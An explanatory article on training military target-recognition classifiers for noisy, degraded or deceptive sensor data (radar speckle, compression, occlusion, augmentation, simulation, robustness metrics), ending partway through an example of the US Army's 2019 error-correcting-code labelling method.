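# Military machine learning on dirty and noisy data: training methods, reliability requirements and field performance

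## What counts as dirty data in a military system?

Dirty data is data that is noisy, incomplete, inconsistent, out of date, mislabelled or falsified. The term covers both the examples used to train a model and the inputs the model receives in use. One military use of such models is automatic target recognition (ATR), in which software detects objects of military interest in sensor data and names their class. ATR usually relies on a classifier, a trained model that assigns an input, such as a radar image, to one of a set of classes, such as tank, truck or missile launcher. The inputs a classifier receives on drones, ships, satellites and missiles are rarely as good as those in a laboratory.

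Training data consists of examples labeled with the correct answer. A training procedure runs each image through the model, measures how far the output is from the label (the loss), and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss. Test data is also labeled, but developers withhold it from training and use it to score the finished model. Operational data is what the sensor collects on a mission. It has no labels, so nobody can score the model during the mission.

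Training and test data are often very similar. MSTAR, an American collection of airborne radar images of military vehicles from the mid-1990s, is still the usual benchmark for radar classifiers. In *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained on 2,747 of its images and tested on 2,425 others, all from the same ten classes. A high score on such a test shows that a model can classify images similar to those it was trained on. Distribution shifts, which are differences between the training data and the data a model receives in use, are common in war.

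A full automatic target recognition (ATR) system detects targets before it classifies them. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classic design to Lincoln Laboratory in 1993. That design first discards obvious background, then separates real targets from natural clutter that resembles them, and finally classifies the targets. The first two steps are detection, and a vehicle they miss never reaches the classifier.

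### One image, from scene to decision

Suppose a drone takes an infrared image of an armoured vehicle at the edge of a wood and sends it to a ground station, where a classifier predicts the vehicle's type.

Some problems in the data originate in the scene, before the sensor records anything. Fog lowers the contrast, a net hides the target's outline, or the crew has turned the turret or strapped equipment to the hull. The weather, viewing angle, range, terrain, sensor and state of the target together make up the operating conditions. Zhou and colleagues note that in radar images, even a small change of angle can alter which parts of a vehicle return the strongest echoes. This increases the differences between images of the same tank and reduces those between images of different vehicles. Public datasets often leave out such problems. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled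 Fog Degradation* (2026) reports that every sequence in Anti-UAV300, a large benchmark for tracking drones from the ground, was recorded in clear air.

Sensor corruption is damage to an input on its way from the scene to the model, and it includes noise, blur, occlusion, dropout and compression. At the sensor, electronic noise disturbs each pixel, vibration smears the image, and an opponent may try to dazzle or jam the equipment. A drone with a weak radio link compresses its images heavily, which discards fine detail, sometimes including the detail that separates one vehicle from another. Compression damage is common enough to appear in research data. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) lists compression artefacts in four public infrared datasets, along with lens reflections, motion blur, defocus and, in one of them, a watermark.

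A clean image can also lead to a wrong answer. An analyst may have labelled some troop carriers as tanks years earlier, and the model learned the mistake. Zhou and colleagues name faint echoes, occlusion and resemblance between classes as causes of such label errors in radar data. Or the classifier may identify the vehicle correctly, but the system then checks it against a target record that is months out of date. In every case, the operator sees only a class name and perhaps a confidence figure, with no indication of which step went wrong.

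### How each kind of sensor goes bad

Infrared and video images suffer from blur, noise, glare, low contrast and weather, and some of these do much more harm than others. In *WiSE-OD* (2025), one version of an infrared detector scores 65.5 on the original images, 56.4 in fog, 31.2 with random noise, 25.0 with motion blur and 9.8 in snow. Because the scores for fog and snow differ so much, a claim that a system "works in bad weather" is not very informative unless it specifies the type of weather.

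Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from echoes gathered along a moving platform's path. It works at night and through cloud, but its images have their own kind of noise, called speckle. Each pixel adds up the echoes of many small reflectors on one patch of ground. Some echoes arrive in step and reinforce each other while others cancel, so a uniform field appears as a grain of bright and dark points. The brightness values of speckle follow a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve with a long tail of very bright points. *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (2026) points out that real speckle behaves differently across an image, although traditional filters often assume that it behaves the same everywhere. Zhou and colleagues observe that the speckle pattern also carries some information about the surface that scattered the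 signal. Tall objects also appear to lean towards the radar, an effect known as layover, and other transmitters interfere with the signal.

Sonar picks up shipping noise and echoes from the seabed and the surface, as well as echoes from the target. Layers of water at different temperatures also bend the sound.

Radio data becomes dirty partly because the signals to be classified keep changing. Older radars had fixed characteristics that a library could store. The Australian Institute for Machine Learning explains in *Defence and security*, a page on its work with Australian defence scientists, that programmable radars can change their signal on the fly or imitate commercial traffic, and that cheap devices are crowding the spectrum.

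Combining data from several sensors adds a timing problem, because two accurate readings can contradict each other if one is older. A2I2's *AI for Noisy Temporal Data* describes an Australian defence project on data from naval platforms, where readings arrive at irregular intervals and different rates from unreliable sensors.

### Faults in the data and robustness in the system

Good data is easier to define than dirty data. The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), which the European Defence Agency hosts, calls a dataset complete when it sufficiently covers the conditions the system is intended for, and consistent when it is free from contradiction and coherent with other data. Data has integrity when nothing has altered or corrupted it during collection, storage or processing. A dataset is representative when its main characteristics are distributed as they are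 in the real inputs.

A dataset can be incomplete because a record has an empty field, which a simple program will find. It can also be incomplete because it has no images of vehicles in snow. Checking individual records will never reveal that gap, because each record is complete.

Robustness is the corresponding property of the system. The TAID group uses the definition in ISO/IEC 22989, which is the ability of a system to maintain its level of performance, as its developers intended, under any circumstances. Nobody can test a system under every circumstance, but a draft standard from ISO/IEC (2025) gives a procedure for assessing robustness. The developer describes the domain of use, lists the disturbances expected there, measures performance with and without each one and in meaningful combinations, and compares the drop with a threshold fixed in advance. The draft separates unusual conditions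 inside the intended domain from conditions outside it. For a classifier meant for European woodland in summer, smoke would be an unusual condition inside the domain, while desert would be outside it.

In *Robustness of Artificial Intelligence for Hybrid Warfare*, published by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, de Marchi, Sharp and colleagues (2021) complained that many projects study how to manipulate machine learning and too few study how to make it robust. They suggested that robust systems might require fundamental changes to how systems are trained, tested and validated.

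### Counting right and wrong answers

Take an invented test in which a system examines 1,000 image patches, 100 of which contain a target.

| | System reports a target | System reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target present | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No target | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Detection probability is the share of real targets that the system reports, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it reports as targets, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Other tests count false alarms per square kilometre or per hour, so the figure can't be interpreted without its unit. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, here (90 + 855) / 1,000, or 94.5%. A system that never reported a target would score 90% on the same test, so accuracy alone is a poor measure when targets are rare.

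An alert is also less likely to be real when targets are rarer, even if the sensor and model perform just as well. If the drone has the same two rates but examines 10,000 patches with only ten targets among them, the system finds nine of the ten and raises about 500 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in fifty is real.

For a classifier that chooses among ten vehicle types, accuracy is the share of images it names correctly. Clean accuracy is that share on undamaged test data that resembles the training data. Most papers lead with this figure.

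Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 of them are correct, it is overconfident by 20 points. The usual summary sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here ECE stands for expected calibration error, $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. Dirty inputs tend to worsen both accuracy and calibration. *From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2026) tested small classifiers on images of traffic signs with added weather effects. In the heaviest rain, a model trained with various artificial distortions got 29.7% of the signs right, with a calibration error of 54.6%. If all of that error was overconfidence,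 the model's average stated confidence was about 84%, which would have misled an operator who trusted it.

### Random damage and deliberate deception

Rain and sensor noise have no aim. An opponent does, and Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, warned NATO readers that nobody designed these techniques to compete with intelligent opponents. The difference is easy to write down. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ the image, $y$ the correct label, $\delta$ the change to the image and $L$ the loss. Random damage calls for an average over the changes that chance produces, and deception calls for the worst change within the opponent's reach:

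$$\text{random: } \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\,[L(f(x+\delta),y)] \qquad\qquad \text{deliberate: } \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta),y)$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ caps the size of the change. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (2026) proposes estimating the average error by repeatedly adding noise to the test images and calculating a confidence interval. The tester learns almost nothing about the maximum error this way, because a radar image of 128 by 128 pixels has 16,384 values to alter, and thousands of random draws can all miss the one combination that flips the answer.

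An attacker who knows the model can work out which changes to an image are likely to fool it. The standard method, projected gradient descent, calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, moves each pixel a small step in that direction, trims any change that exceeds a set limit, and repeats. The result is an adversarial input, which is one altered on purpose to make a model give a wrong answer. Wickramasinghe and colleagues ran 20 such steps on MSTAR images and let no pixel change by more than about 3% of the brightness range. Although their classifiers had already trained on attacks of this kind, one fell from 97.6% accuracy on clean images to 75.7% under attack. Another fell from 94.8% to 83.8%, so the model with the better clean score did worse under attack. One of the smallest drops in the study, from 45.0% to 39.0%, was in a ship classifier that was wrong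 more often than right even on clean images. The ISO/IEC draft allows evaluators to judge robustness by the drop alone, but they also need a minimum level of performance.

Training a model to resist deliberate attacks may not help it in bad weather. In the heaviest rain of the Lincoln Laboratory tests, a model trained against deliberate pixel changes identified 54.0% of the signs correctly, compared with 57.9% for an ordinary model. The gap is small and the tests used tiny images of traffic signs, so the result does not prove that such training does harm, but it does show that robustness to attack is no substitute for testing in rain. Random faults also differ from one another. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that extra training on blurred or noisy pictures improved image models' performance on the fault they were trained on, but neither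 helped nor harmed it on other families of damage.

Pixel attacks require access to the digital image between the sensor and the model, which limits their practical use. Most battlefield deception works through the sensor instead, using decoys, nets, jamming and imitated signals, and is not bound by the 3% limit. A good decoy tank can produce a sharp, noise-free image that passes every check of image quality, because the fault lies in the scene. A convincing decoy may raise neither aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, nor epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned.

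### What is different about military use

Fog and bad labels affect civilian systems too, but military data is harder to collect. A developer who needs more pictures of traffic signs can take them, and the collection that the Lincoln Laboratory team used has about 2.2 million images of 14 kinds of sign, counting artificial ones. MSTAR has 14,557 images of ten types of vehicle. Zhou and colleagues explain that measured radar images are expensive, labelling them takes expertise, and simulated ones differ from real ones. An army also can't put its enemy's newest vehicle on a test range and photograph it from every side. Researchers use the data they can get. The Australian naval project, for example, tested its prototype on road traffic, electricity demand and solar power as well as on two defence case studies.

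Unlike rain, an opponent adapts to the classifier. A crew that finds out which nets defeat a drone's software will use more of those nets, so test results against deception become outdated as the opponent adapts.

Onboard computers are small, and shrinking a model to fit one can make it less robust. On a chip comparable to those used in space, Wickramasinghe and colleagues cut the time that one radar classifier needed per image from 17.4 to 3.3 milliseconds by removing parts of the model. Clean accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 97.2%, but accuracy under attack fell from 75.7% to 70.8%, a loss that a developer who checked only clean accuracy would have missed. The ISO/IEC draft recommends reassessing a model when deployment changes its arithmetic or the technology it runs on.

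Classification errors can kill people, and how directly they do so depends on how much human control there is between the classifier and the weapon. The TAID group describes five levels of autonomy. At the first, a person selects the targets and starts any attack. At the second, a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them, so a decoy that fools the model must also fool the person. At the third, the program selects targets and a person must approve them. If that person relies on the model's confidence figure, poor calibration can lead them to approve a wrong target. At the fourth, the program attacks while a supervisor watches and can abort. At the fifth, the program selects and attacks targets according to goals that people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

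## How are classifiers trained to work on noisy sensor data?

Radar satellites and aircraft often collect more data than their radio links can carry, so they compress it. Chrabot (2026), in *Task-Based Evaluation of Raw Radar Data Compression*, measured how compression affects a classifier trained only on uncompressed images. The classifier was a small convolutional neural network, a model that slides learned filters across an image to pick out local patterns. Chrabot trained it on MSTAR radar images of three vehicles (the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72), then left it unchanged. The test used 300 other images, taken from a slightly lower angle, which Chrabot compressed and restored with several codecs (compression methods) at several settings.

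| Codec | Bits per radar sample | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 89.3% |
| JPEG2000 | 3.9 | 89.7% |
| HEVC | 3.5 | 88.3% |
| BAQ | 4.1 | 58.3% |
| JPEG2000 | 1.0 | 57.7% |
| HEVC | 1.4 | 48.0% |

JPEG2000 is an image format, and HEVC is a video format. Block-adaptive quantization (BAQ) rounds each sample to one of a few levels. Radar satellites have used it for three decades.

The sampling error of an accuracy $p$ on 300 images is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/300}$, which is 1.8 points at 89.3% and 2.9 points at 48.0%. The true accuracy under the harshest HEVC setting in the table is probably between 42% and 54%, compared with 33% for random guessing among three classes. The differences among the first three rows are within the sampling error, so mild compression with JPEG2000 or HEVC did not measurably reduce accuracy. A weaker version of the classifier, which scored 86.0% on clean images, fell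 to 47.7% under the same harsh HEVC setting.

Compression can also create false targets. On a radar image of the port of Vancouver, JPEG2000 at 2 bits per sample preserved 91% of the 22,860 detections that a standard detector had made in the original, but added 34,916 new ones.

Chrabot did not retrain the classifier on compressed images, so the fall to 48% has two causes. Compression destroyed some information, which no training can recover. It also added unfamiliar patterns, which the classifier might have learned to handle with retraining.

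### Cleaning the signal first

One remedy is to remove the noise before classification. The simplest tool is a box filter, which replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood. This smooths away most of the random bright and dark points, but also small real details, such as the bright echo from the corner of a turret.

Correcting for noise does not always improve classification. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) looked for places inside a pretrained radar model where a repair would undo the damage from speckle, the grainy noise in radar images. A learned corrector improved the model's reconstruction of the scene, although a box filter improved it more. Most of these repairs did not clearly improve classification.

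Some radio classifiers identify a signal's modulation, the way a transmitter encodes information in a radio wave. *BR-FiLM* (2026) warns that denoising can remove the subtle variations in phase and amplitude that distinguish one modulation from another. Its method leaves the signal unchanged and gives the network information about how noisy the channel is, so that the network can adjust its processing at several stages. Average accuracy rose from 61.8% to 67.7%, and from 37.1% to 46.4% on the noisiest signals.

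A compromise is to put the denoising inside the network, so that training can adjust it to keep whatever helps classification. *Cross-Validated Cross-Channel Self-Attention and Denoising for Automatic Modulation Classification* (Suman and Qu, 2026) does this with blocks that suppress weak internal values. In tests on 24 modulations at 26 noise levels, the number of denoising blocks strongly affected accuracy when noise was moderate or heavy.

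In passive sonar, which only listens, the noise can resemble the target. Ships' machinery produces steady tones that appear as peaks in the sound's spectrum, but *From Signals to Evidence* (2026) points out that background noise and brief interference produce false peaks too. A filter that keeps only strong peaks will keep some of the false ones and discard faint real ones.

Cleaned data can also help when it is used only in training. *SAFE* (2024) trains a radar model on both speckled and cleaned images so that it learns to tolerate speckle. After training, the model can take speckled images without a separate filter.

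### Adding noise to the training data

The most common remedy works the other way round. Developers damage some of the training images on purpose and keep the correct labels, a technique called noise augmentation. Let $c$ be a corruption operator, which is a function that damages an image, drawn at random from a set $\mathcal{C}$ of expected faults. If $p$ is the share of damaged images, training looks for the model settings $\theta$ that minimise

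$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[(1-p)\,L(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)+p\;\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\mathcal{C}}\,L(f_\theta(c(x_i)),y_i)\Big]$$

where $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta$ the classifier and $L$ the loss. With $p=0$, this is ordinary training.

Take one image of a tank, and let the loss be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to "tank". Suppose that a possible adjustment to the model would make it slightly less sure about the clean image and much surer about a noisy copy:

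| | Probability, clean | Probability, noisy | Loss, $p=0$ | Loss, $p=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the adjustment | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.105 | 0.256 |
| After the adjustment | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.163 | 0.182 |

If all the training images are clean, the adjustment raises the loss, so training avoids it, but if a tenth of them are noisy, the adjustment lowers the loss. A small share of noisy images can have a large effect because the model does so badly on them at first. In this example, they contribute 63% of the total loss before the adjustment. The adjustment also makes the model slightly less confident on clean images.

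Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center measured how much noisy training data is enough to make an image classifier more robust in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026). They used CIFAR-10, a civilian collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, with nine shares of damaged images, from 0% to 100%, and ran each experiment ten times. The damage was random noise, blur, or "salt-and-pepper" noise, which sets scattered pixels to the darkest or brightest value.

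A network trained only on clean images classified about 25% of test images correctly when salt-and-pepper noise affected 20% of the pixels in each one. Networks trained on sets in which 10–20% of the images were noisy got about 91% right. They also got about 91% right on clean photographs, compared with about 93% for a network trained without noise. Under the strongest blur, including the same share of blurred images in training raised accuracy from about 20% to over 80%. However, training on blur reduced accuracy on clean images more than training on noise did, with a drop of around 20% in networks trained on large shares of heavily blurred images.

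These are large gains for a change that takes little effort, but the tests covered only the type of damage each network had trained on. The results therefore show only that a developer can prepare a network for a fault known in advance.

Radio classifiers use similar methods. *Enhancing Automatic Modulation Recognition With a Reconstruction-Driven Vision Transformer Under Limited Labels* (2025) lists three ways to make new training signals from existing ones: rotating the signal's phase in quarter turns, mirroring its components, and adding random noise.

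The best mix of faults to train on depends on the sensor. *AVID* (2026) compared visible and infrared images of tiny airborne targets and calculated an upper bound on the error in telling their classes apart. Heavy speckle noise raised the bound from 0.15 to 0.38 in visible images, but only from 0.16 to 0.22 in infrared. Gaussian blur, which resembles poor focus, was slightly more harmful in infrared, while motion blur was more harmful in visible images. The bounds come from statistical curves fitted to the data, so they indicate which faults matter most but do not predict any detector's error rate.

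Augmentation can also destroy information the classifier needs. Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025), in *YOLOatr*, trained a detector on the US Army's infrared videos of vehicles at ranges of a kilometre or more, where a vehicle may fill only a few pixels. They kept changes of brightness and contrast, which imitate weather and time of day. They turned off shearing, which slants the image, and rarely used a common method that tiles several shrunken images together, because both would have damaged targets that were already barely visible. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) describes a method that adds targets instead of noise, inserting them into infrared video and keeping them consistent from frame to frame.

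### Simulating the sensor

Generic noise is a poor imitation of some sensors. Speckle, for example, multiplies the signal, whereas ordinary electronic noise is added to it. If $x$ is the true brightness of a patch of ground, a standard model of the recorded brightness is

$$z = x\,n,\qquad n\sim\text{Gamma}(m,\,1/m)$$

where $n$ averages 1 and has variance $1/m$, and $m$ is the number of independent radar views averaged into the image. With a single view, a vehicle pixel of true brightness 100 varies with a standard deviation of 100, and a shadow pixel of brightness 10 with a standard deviation of 10. Averaging four views halves both figures. If a developer instead added noise with a standard deviation of 10 to every pixel, the vehicle would hardly change, while the noise would swamp the shadow.

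*A Task-Driven and Quality-Assured Agent Framework for SAR Data Generation* (2026) cautions that common ways of varying photographs can alter the shadows and strong reflection points in a radar image. For instance, rotating the image turns a vehicle's shadow in a direction the radar could not have produced.

Simulating the whole radar image avoids this and also helps when no real images of a target exist. The French defence ministry has funded such work at the company Scalian. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) started from 3D models of ten vehicles found online. Their simulator, Salsa, traces radar waves as they bounce between the vehicle and the ground, and produces an ideal, noise-free image. During training, a second program randomly varies the background echoes, the sensor's electronic noise, the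 resolution and the target's position, then applies the blurring of a real radar. It also adds small adversarial changes to make the classifier's task harder.

The finished system was trained only on simulated images, yet it classified 87% of the real MSTAR test images correctly. A-ConvNets, a convolutional network trained on real MSTAR images, scored 99.1% on the standard ten-class test, so training on simulated images lowered accuracy by about twelve points. The lower accuracy may be acceptable for an enemy vehicle that nobody has been able to image with radar.

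Accuracy depended on how the simulation handled reflections between the vehicle and the ground. It was 77.9% when the simulation left them out, 79.4% with a perfectly flat ground, and 82.3% to 86.4% with various rough surfaces. When the surface varied from image to image during training, single classifiers averaged 86.5%, about the same as with the best single surface. Varying the surface is useful because an army won't know in advance what ground its enemy will park on. MSTAR is a poor test of that benefit because its vehicles apparently all stood in the same field. In simulated tests, classifiers trained on one surface lost an average of 3.7 percentage points of accuracy when the surface changed.

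Any simulator also has its own errors, which a classifier can learn. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) compared Salsa with an older simulator, using the same vehicle models and training method. Training on the older simulator's images gave 80.6% accuracy on real images, compared with 86.4% for Salsa's images and 87.9% for a mixture of the two. The classifier trained on the mixture still mistook 20.4% of T-72 tanks for the similar T-62.

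### Hiding parts of the image

Vehicles in the field are often partly hidden by trees, smoke or camouflage. In occlusion training, the developer covers part of a training image, for example with a grey square, and keeps the label. If the square covers the turret, the model must use the hull, wheels or outline to lower its loss. The radar equivalent is to delete strong echoes. In the 2025 study, Camus and colleagues randomly removed the target's brightest points during training.

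Some kinds of occlusion are much harder for classifiers than others. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested this for two European Defence Fund projects. CLIP is a type of model that learns from images and captions on the internet. It converts an image and a set of written class names into lists of numbers and chooses the name whose list is closest to the image's. It can therefore classify vehicles "zero-shot", meaning without any labelled training images of them.

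The team collected about 50 photographs of each of 18 military vehicles and reserved about 30 of each for testing. They covered the test images with grey shapes, from 0% to 100% of the image in steps of 5%. Some shapes hid large connected areas, like a wall or a row of tree trunks, and others were small and scattered, like rain or snow. The robustness score was the average accuracy across these steps divided by the accuracy on uncovered images.

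One model with a clean accuracy of 81.0% had a robustness score of about 79% when large connected areas were covered and 61% for rain and snow. When around 80% of the image was covered, its accuracy fell by 21.6 points with vertical bars and by 60.2 points with simulated rain. A large obstacle leaves some parts of the vehicle intact, whereas scattered marks damage every part at once.

Network design also affected robustness. A transformer and a convolutional network had the same accuracy on clean images, 34.8%, but under snow the transformer scored 60.0% for robustness and the convolutional network 38.2%. A transformer compares all parts of an image with one another from the start, while a convolutional network begins with small areas, each of which can be spoiled by a few snowflakes.

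The test images were simpler than real weather because the marks were opaque and uniformly grey. The team ran each test only once, and none of the models had been trained on these occlusions. Van Woerden and colleagues recommend such training but did not measure how much it would help. Their results suggest that it should include rain and snow as well as large blocks.

### Pretraining on broad data

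Military datasets are small, so developers often start with a model already trained on a large general collection and fine-tune it, meaning they continue training it on their own data. The first stage, called pretraining, often needs no labels. In one common method, the developer hides patches of an image and trains the model to fill them in.

For radar, researchers adapt this task to speckle. *SARMAE* (2025) adds simulated speckle to radar images, hides patches, and trains the model to restore the original images. Those originals already contain speckle, so the model never has a perfectly clean target. Another radar model, SARATR-X, trains first on ordinary photographs and then on radar images. It fills in edges and gradients instead of raw brightness, which reduces the influence of speckle (*SAMBA*, 2026). According to *XuanJian-DINOSAR* (2026), the US Air Force's research laboratory has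 also adapted a model pretrained on ordinary images by continuing its training on a selected radar collection.

Fine-tuning improves accuracy on the new data but can erase some of the robustness that the model gained from broader data. The TNO team compared a CLIP model before and after fine-tuning on 16 images of each vehicle:

| Fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | Robustness score, snow | Average accuracy, snow |
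|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 54.0% | 30.0% |
| Final layer only | 84.0% | 36.0% | 30.2% |
| Whole model | 93.3% | 44.5% | 41.5% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Both kinds of fine-tuning lowered the robustness score, but that score is relative to clean accuracy, so a model with higher clean accuracy can score lower even when it is just as accurate on degraded images. In absolute terms, fine-tuning the whole model helped. Van Woerden and colleagues found that it matched or beat the original at every level of snow. Fine-tuning only the final layer was riskier. With 30% of the image covered, that version got 43.1% right, compared with 49.1% for the model that had never trained on the vehicles.

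*WiSE-OD* offers a way to keep more of the original robustness. It averages each internal number of the pretrained model, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$, with the corresponding number of the fine-tuned model, $\theta_{\text{fine}}$:

$$\theta=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{pre}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{fine}},\qquad \lambda=0.5$$

The test used a pedestrian detector trained first on visible images and then on infrared ones. After ordinary fine-tuning, it scored 93.7 out of 100 on clean infrared images and an average of 56.4 across 14 kinds of damage. The blended model scored 96.1 on clean images and averaged 75.1 on damaged ones. In this study, fine-tuning only the final layers also beat ordinary fine-tuning on damaged images, with an average of 71.0. The TNO result was the opposite, so developers can't assume either method is safer without testing it on their own model and sensor.

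Pretraining does not always help. Safdar and colleagues got slightly better results on Army infrared images by training from scratch than by starting from a model pretrained on ordinary photographs.

### Damage that the training did not include

All these methods depend on the developer's guess about what will go wrong. According to earlier research summarised in *Structural Preservation Governs Data Augmentation in Deep Learning-Based Laser Speckle Material Classification* (2026), training helps more when the simulated damage closely matches the damage that occurs in use, and robustness to artificial damage is a different goal from robustness to natural changes in the data.

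A detector with a good average score can still fail completely on one type of image degradation. Under a severe loss of contrast, the fine-tuned pedestrian detector scored 0 and the blended version scored 10.6, while the original detector, which had never trained on infrared images, scored 47.5. Infrared images have little contrast to begin with, so military users should expect this fault.

The simulated strength of a fault may also be unrealistic. *AegisBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding people in aerial search-and-rescue images, does not match its severity levels to measurements from real incidents. It also scales the blur to the size of the image, so at the same severity level the blur is 100 pixels long in one dataset and 16 in another, although most people in both are about 32 to 96 pixels across. The same level can therefore smear a person completely in the first dataset but only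 soften the outline in the second.

Some changes are hard to imitate by damaging images. Safdar and colleagues' infrared detector scored 99.6% at the ranges it had trained on, from 1 to 2.5 kilometres, but 37.7% at 3 kilometres. The standard version scored 26.3% at that distance, so their changes to the network and the augmentation had helped, but the detector would still be unreliable there. Sonar classifiers have a similar weakness. *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks* (2025) reports that accuracy still falls by ten points or more when the distance to the ship or the depth of the seabed changes.

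When noise is too strong, the signal no longer contains enough information to classify it, and more training can't help. *MCANet* (2025) tested a radio classifier designed for heavy noise. The classifier made almost no errors when the signal had ten times the power of the noise, but it did little better than guessing when the noise had 100 times the power of the signal. In such conditions, the system needs a stronger signal or a second sensor.

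### Limits of onboard computing

Zhou and colleagues include efficiency among the four basic requirements for radar target recognition, because aircraft and satellites have limited computing power, memory and electricity. Noise augmentation, occlusion training and weight blending add computation only before deployment, so the finished model runs as fast as before, but a separate denoising step adds computation on board for every image.

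Larger models tend to be more robust, which is a problem for small drones. In the TNO tests, the average robustness score rose from 56.0% for a model with 90 million parameters to 76.6% for a related model with 1.88 billion. The infrared detector from Safdar and colleagues has about 7 million parameters and processes an image in 4.5 milliseconds. However, they measured that speed on a data-centre processor, which a vehicle is unlikely to carry.

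Some high scores also rely on repeated computation. Camus and colleagues reached 87% by averaging the answers of five networks, each run on 20 slightly shifted copies of the image, so each final answer took 100 network runs. Using five networks instead of one added only half a percentage point.

Compression involves a similar choice. By Chrabot's estimate, BAQ needs about ten operations per sample and JPEG2000 needs between 100 and 1,000. At about 4 bits per sample, the classifier was right 58.3% of the time after BAQ and 89.7% after JPEG2000. Those figures are for finished radar images, however. To get the better result, an aircraft has to turn the raw echoes into an image on board before transmitting anything, which is itself demanding.

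## Did the US Army's 2019 method for dirty and deceptive data work?

In 2019, Verma and Swami, two scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory, changed the labels a classifier trains on, rather than the images, as noise augmentation does. In *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, they gave each class a longer label made of 1s and −1s, so that a few wrong outputs would not produce a wrong answer. They presented the method at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The laboratory said in a January 2020 press release, *Army scientists train machine learning models to wrangle dirty data*, that the method helped models withstand "dirty and deceptive data".

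The claim about deceptive data failed within weeks, when other researchers cut the model's accuracy under attack from 57% to under 5%. The claim about dirty data depends on a small improvement under random pixel noise, which the same researchers did not examine.

### From one-hot labels to codewords

An ordinary classifier has one output per class, and its training labels are "one-hot", meaning that each contains a single 1. With three classes, the label for a tank might be (1, 0, 0), for a truck (0, 1, 0) and for a missile launcher (0, 0, 1). The network gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

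$$p(k)=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

The exponentials exaggerate the differences between scores. With two classes, a lead of 0.4 gives the leading class a probability of about 60%, and a lead of 5 gives it 99.3%. The probabilities are therefore close only when the scores are nearly equal. Verma and Swami argued that this makes classifiers overconfident on strange or manipulated inputs. In the reviews that NeurIPS published (2019), one reviewer objected that what matters is how often real inputs produce nearly equal scores, not how small a part of the range of possible scores such scores occupy.

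Verma and Swami took their alternative from coding theory, which studies how to send messages reliably over noisy channels. A sender replaces each message with a longer codeword, and the receiver picks the valid codeword closest to what arrived. The Hamming distance between two codewords is the number of positions in which they differ. If every pair of codewords is at least $d$ apart, the receiver can correct up to $\lfloor (d-1)/2 \rfloor$ flipped bits. One-hot labels are only 2 apart, so the receiver can't correct even one flipped bit.

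The Army method takes its codewords from Hadamard matrices, which are square tables of 1s and −1s in which any two rows differ in exactly half their positions. This is close to the best possible separation. A result called Plotkin's bound limits the distance between $M$ codewords of $N$ bits:

$$d\le\left\lfloor\frac{N}{2}\cdot\frac{M}{M-1}\right\rfloor$$

For eight classes and eight bits, the limit is 4, which a Hadamard code reaches.

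The network then has one output per bit. The function tanh squeezes each logit $z_j$ into the range from −1 to 1. Each class gets a score $s_k$ for how well the outputs match its codeword $C_k$, and its probability is its share of the positive scores:

$$s_k=\sum_{j=1}^{N} C_{kj}\tanh(z_j),\qquad p(k)=\frac{\max(s_k,0)}{\sum_i\max(s_i,0)}$$

### An example with eight vehicles

Suppose a classifier distinguishes eight vehicles, each with an 8-bit Hadamard codeword, and the image shows a tank. In the table, + stands for 1 and − for −1.

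| Class | Codeword | Score, all outputs correct | Score, second output flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep | + + + + + + + + | 0 | −2 |
| Truck | + − + − + − + − | 0 | 2 |
| Tank | + + − − + + − − | 8 | 6 |
| Howitzer | + − − + + − − + | 0 | 2 |
| Bus | + + + + − − − − | 0 | −2 |
| Missile launcher | + − + − − + − + | 0 | 2 |
| Bulldozer | + + − − − − + + | 0 | −2 |
| Troop carrier | + − − + − + + − | 0 | 2 |

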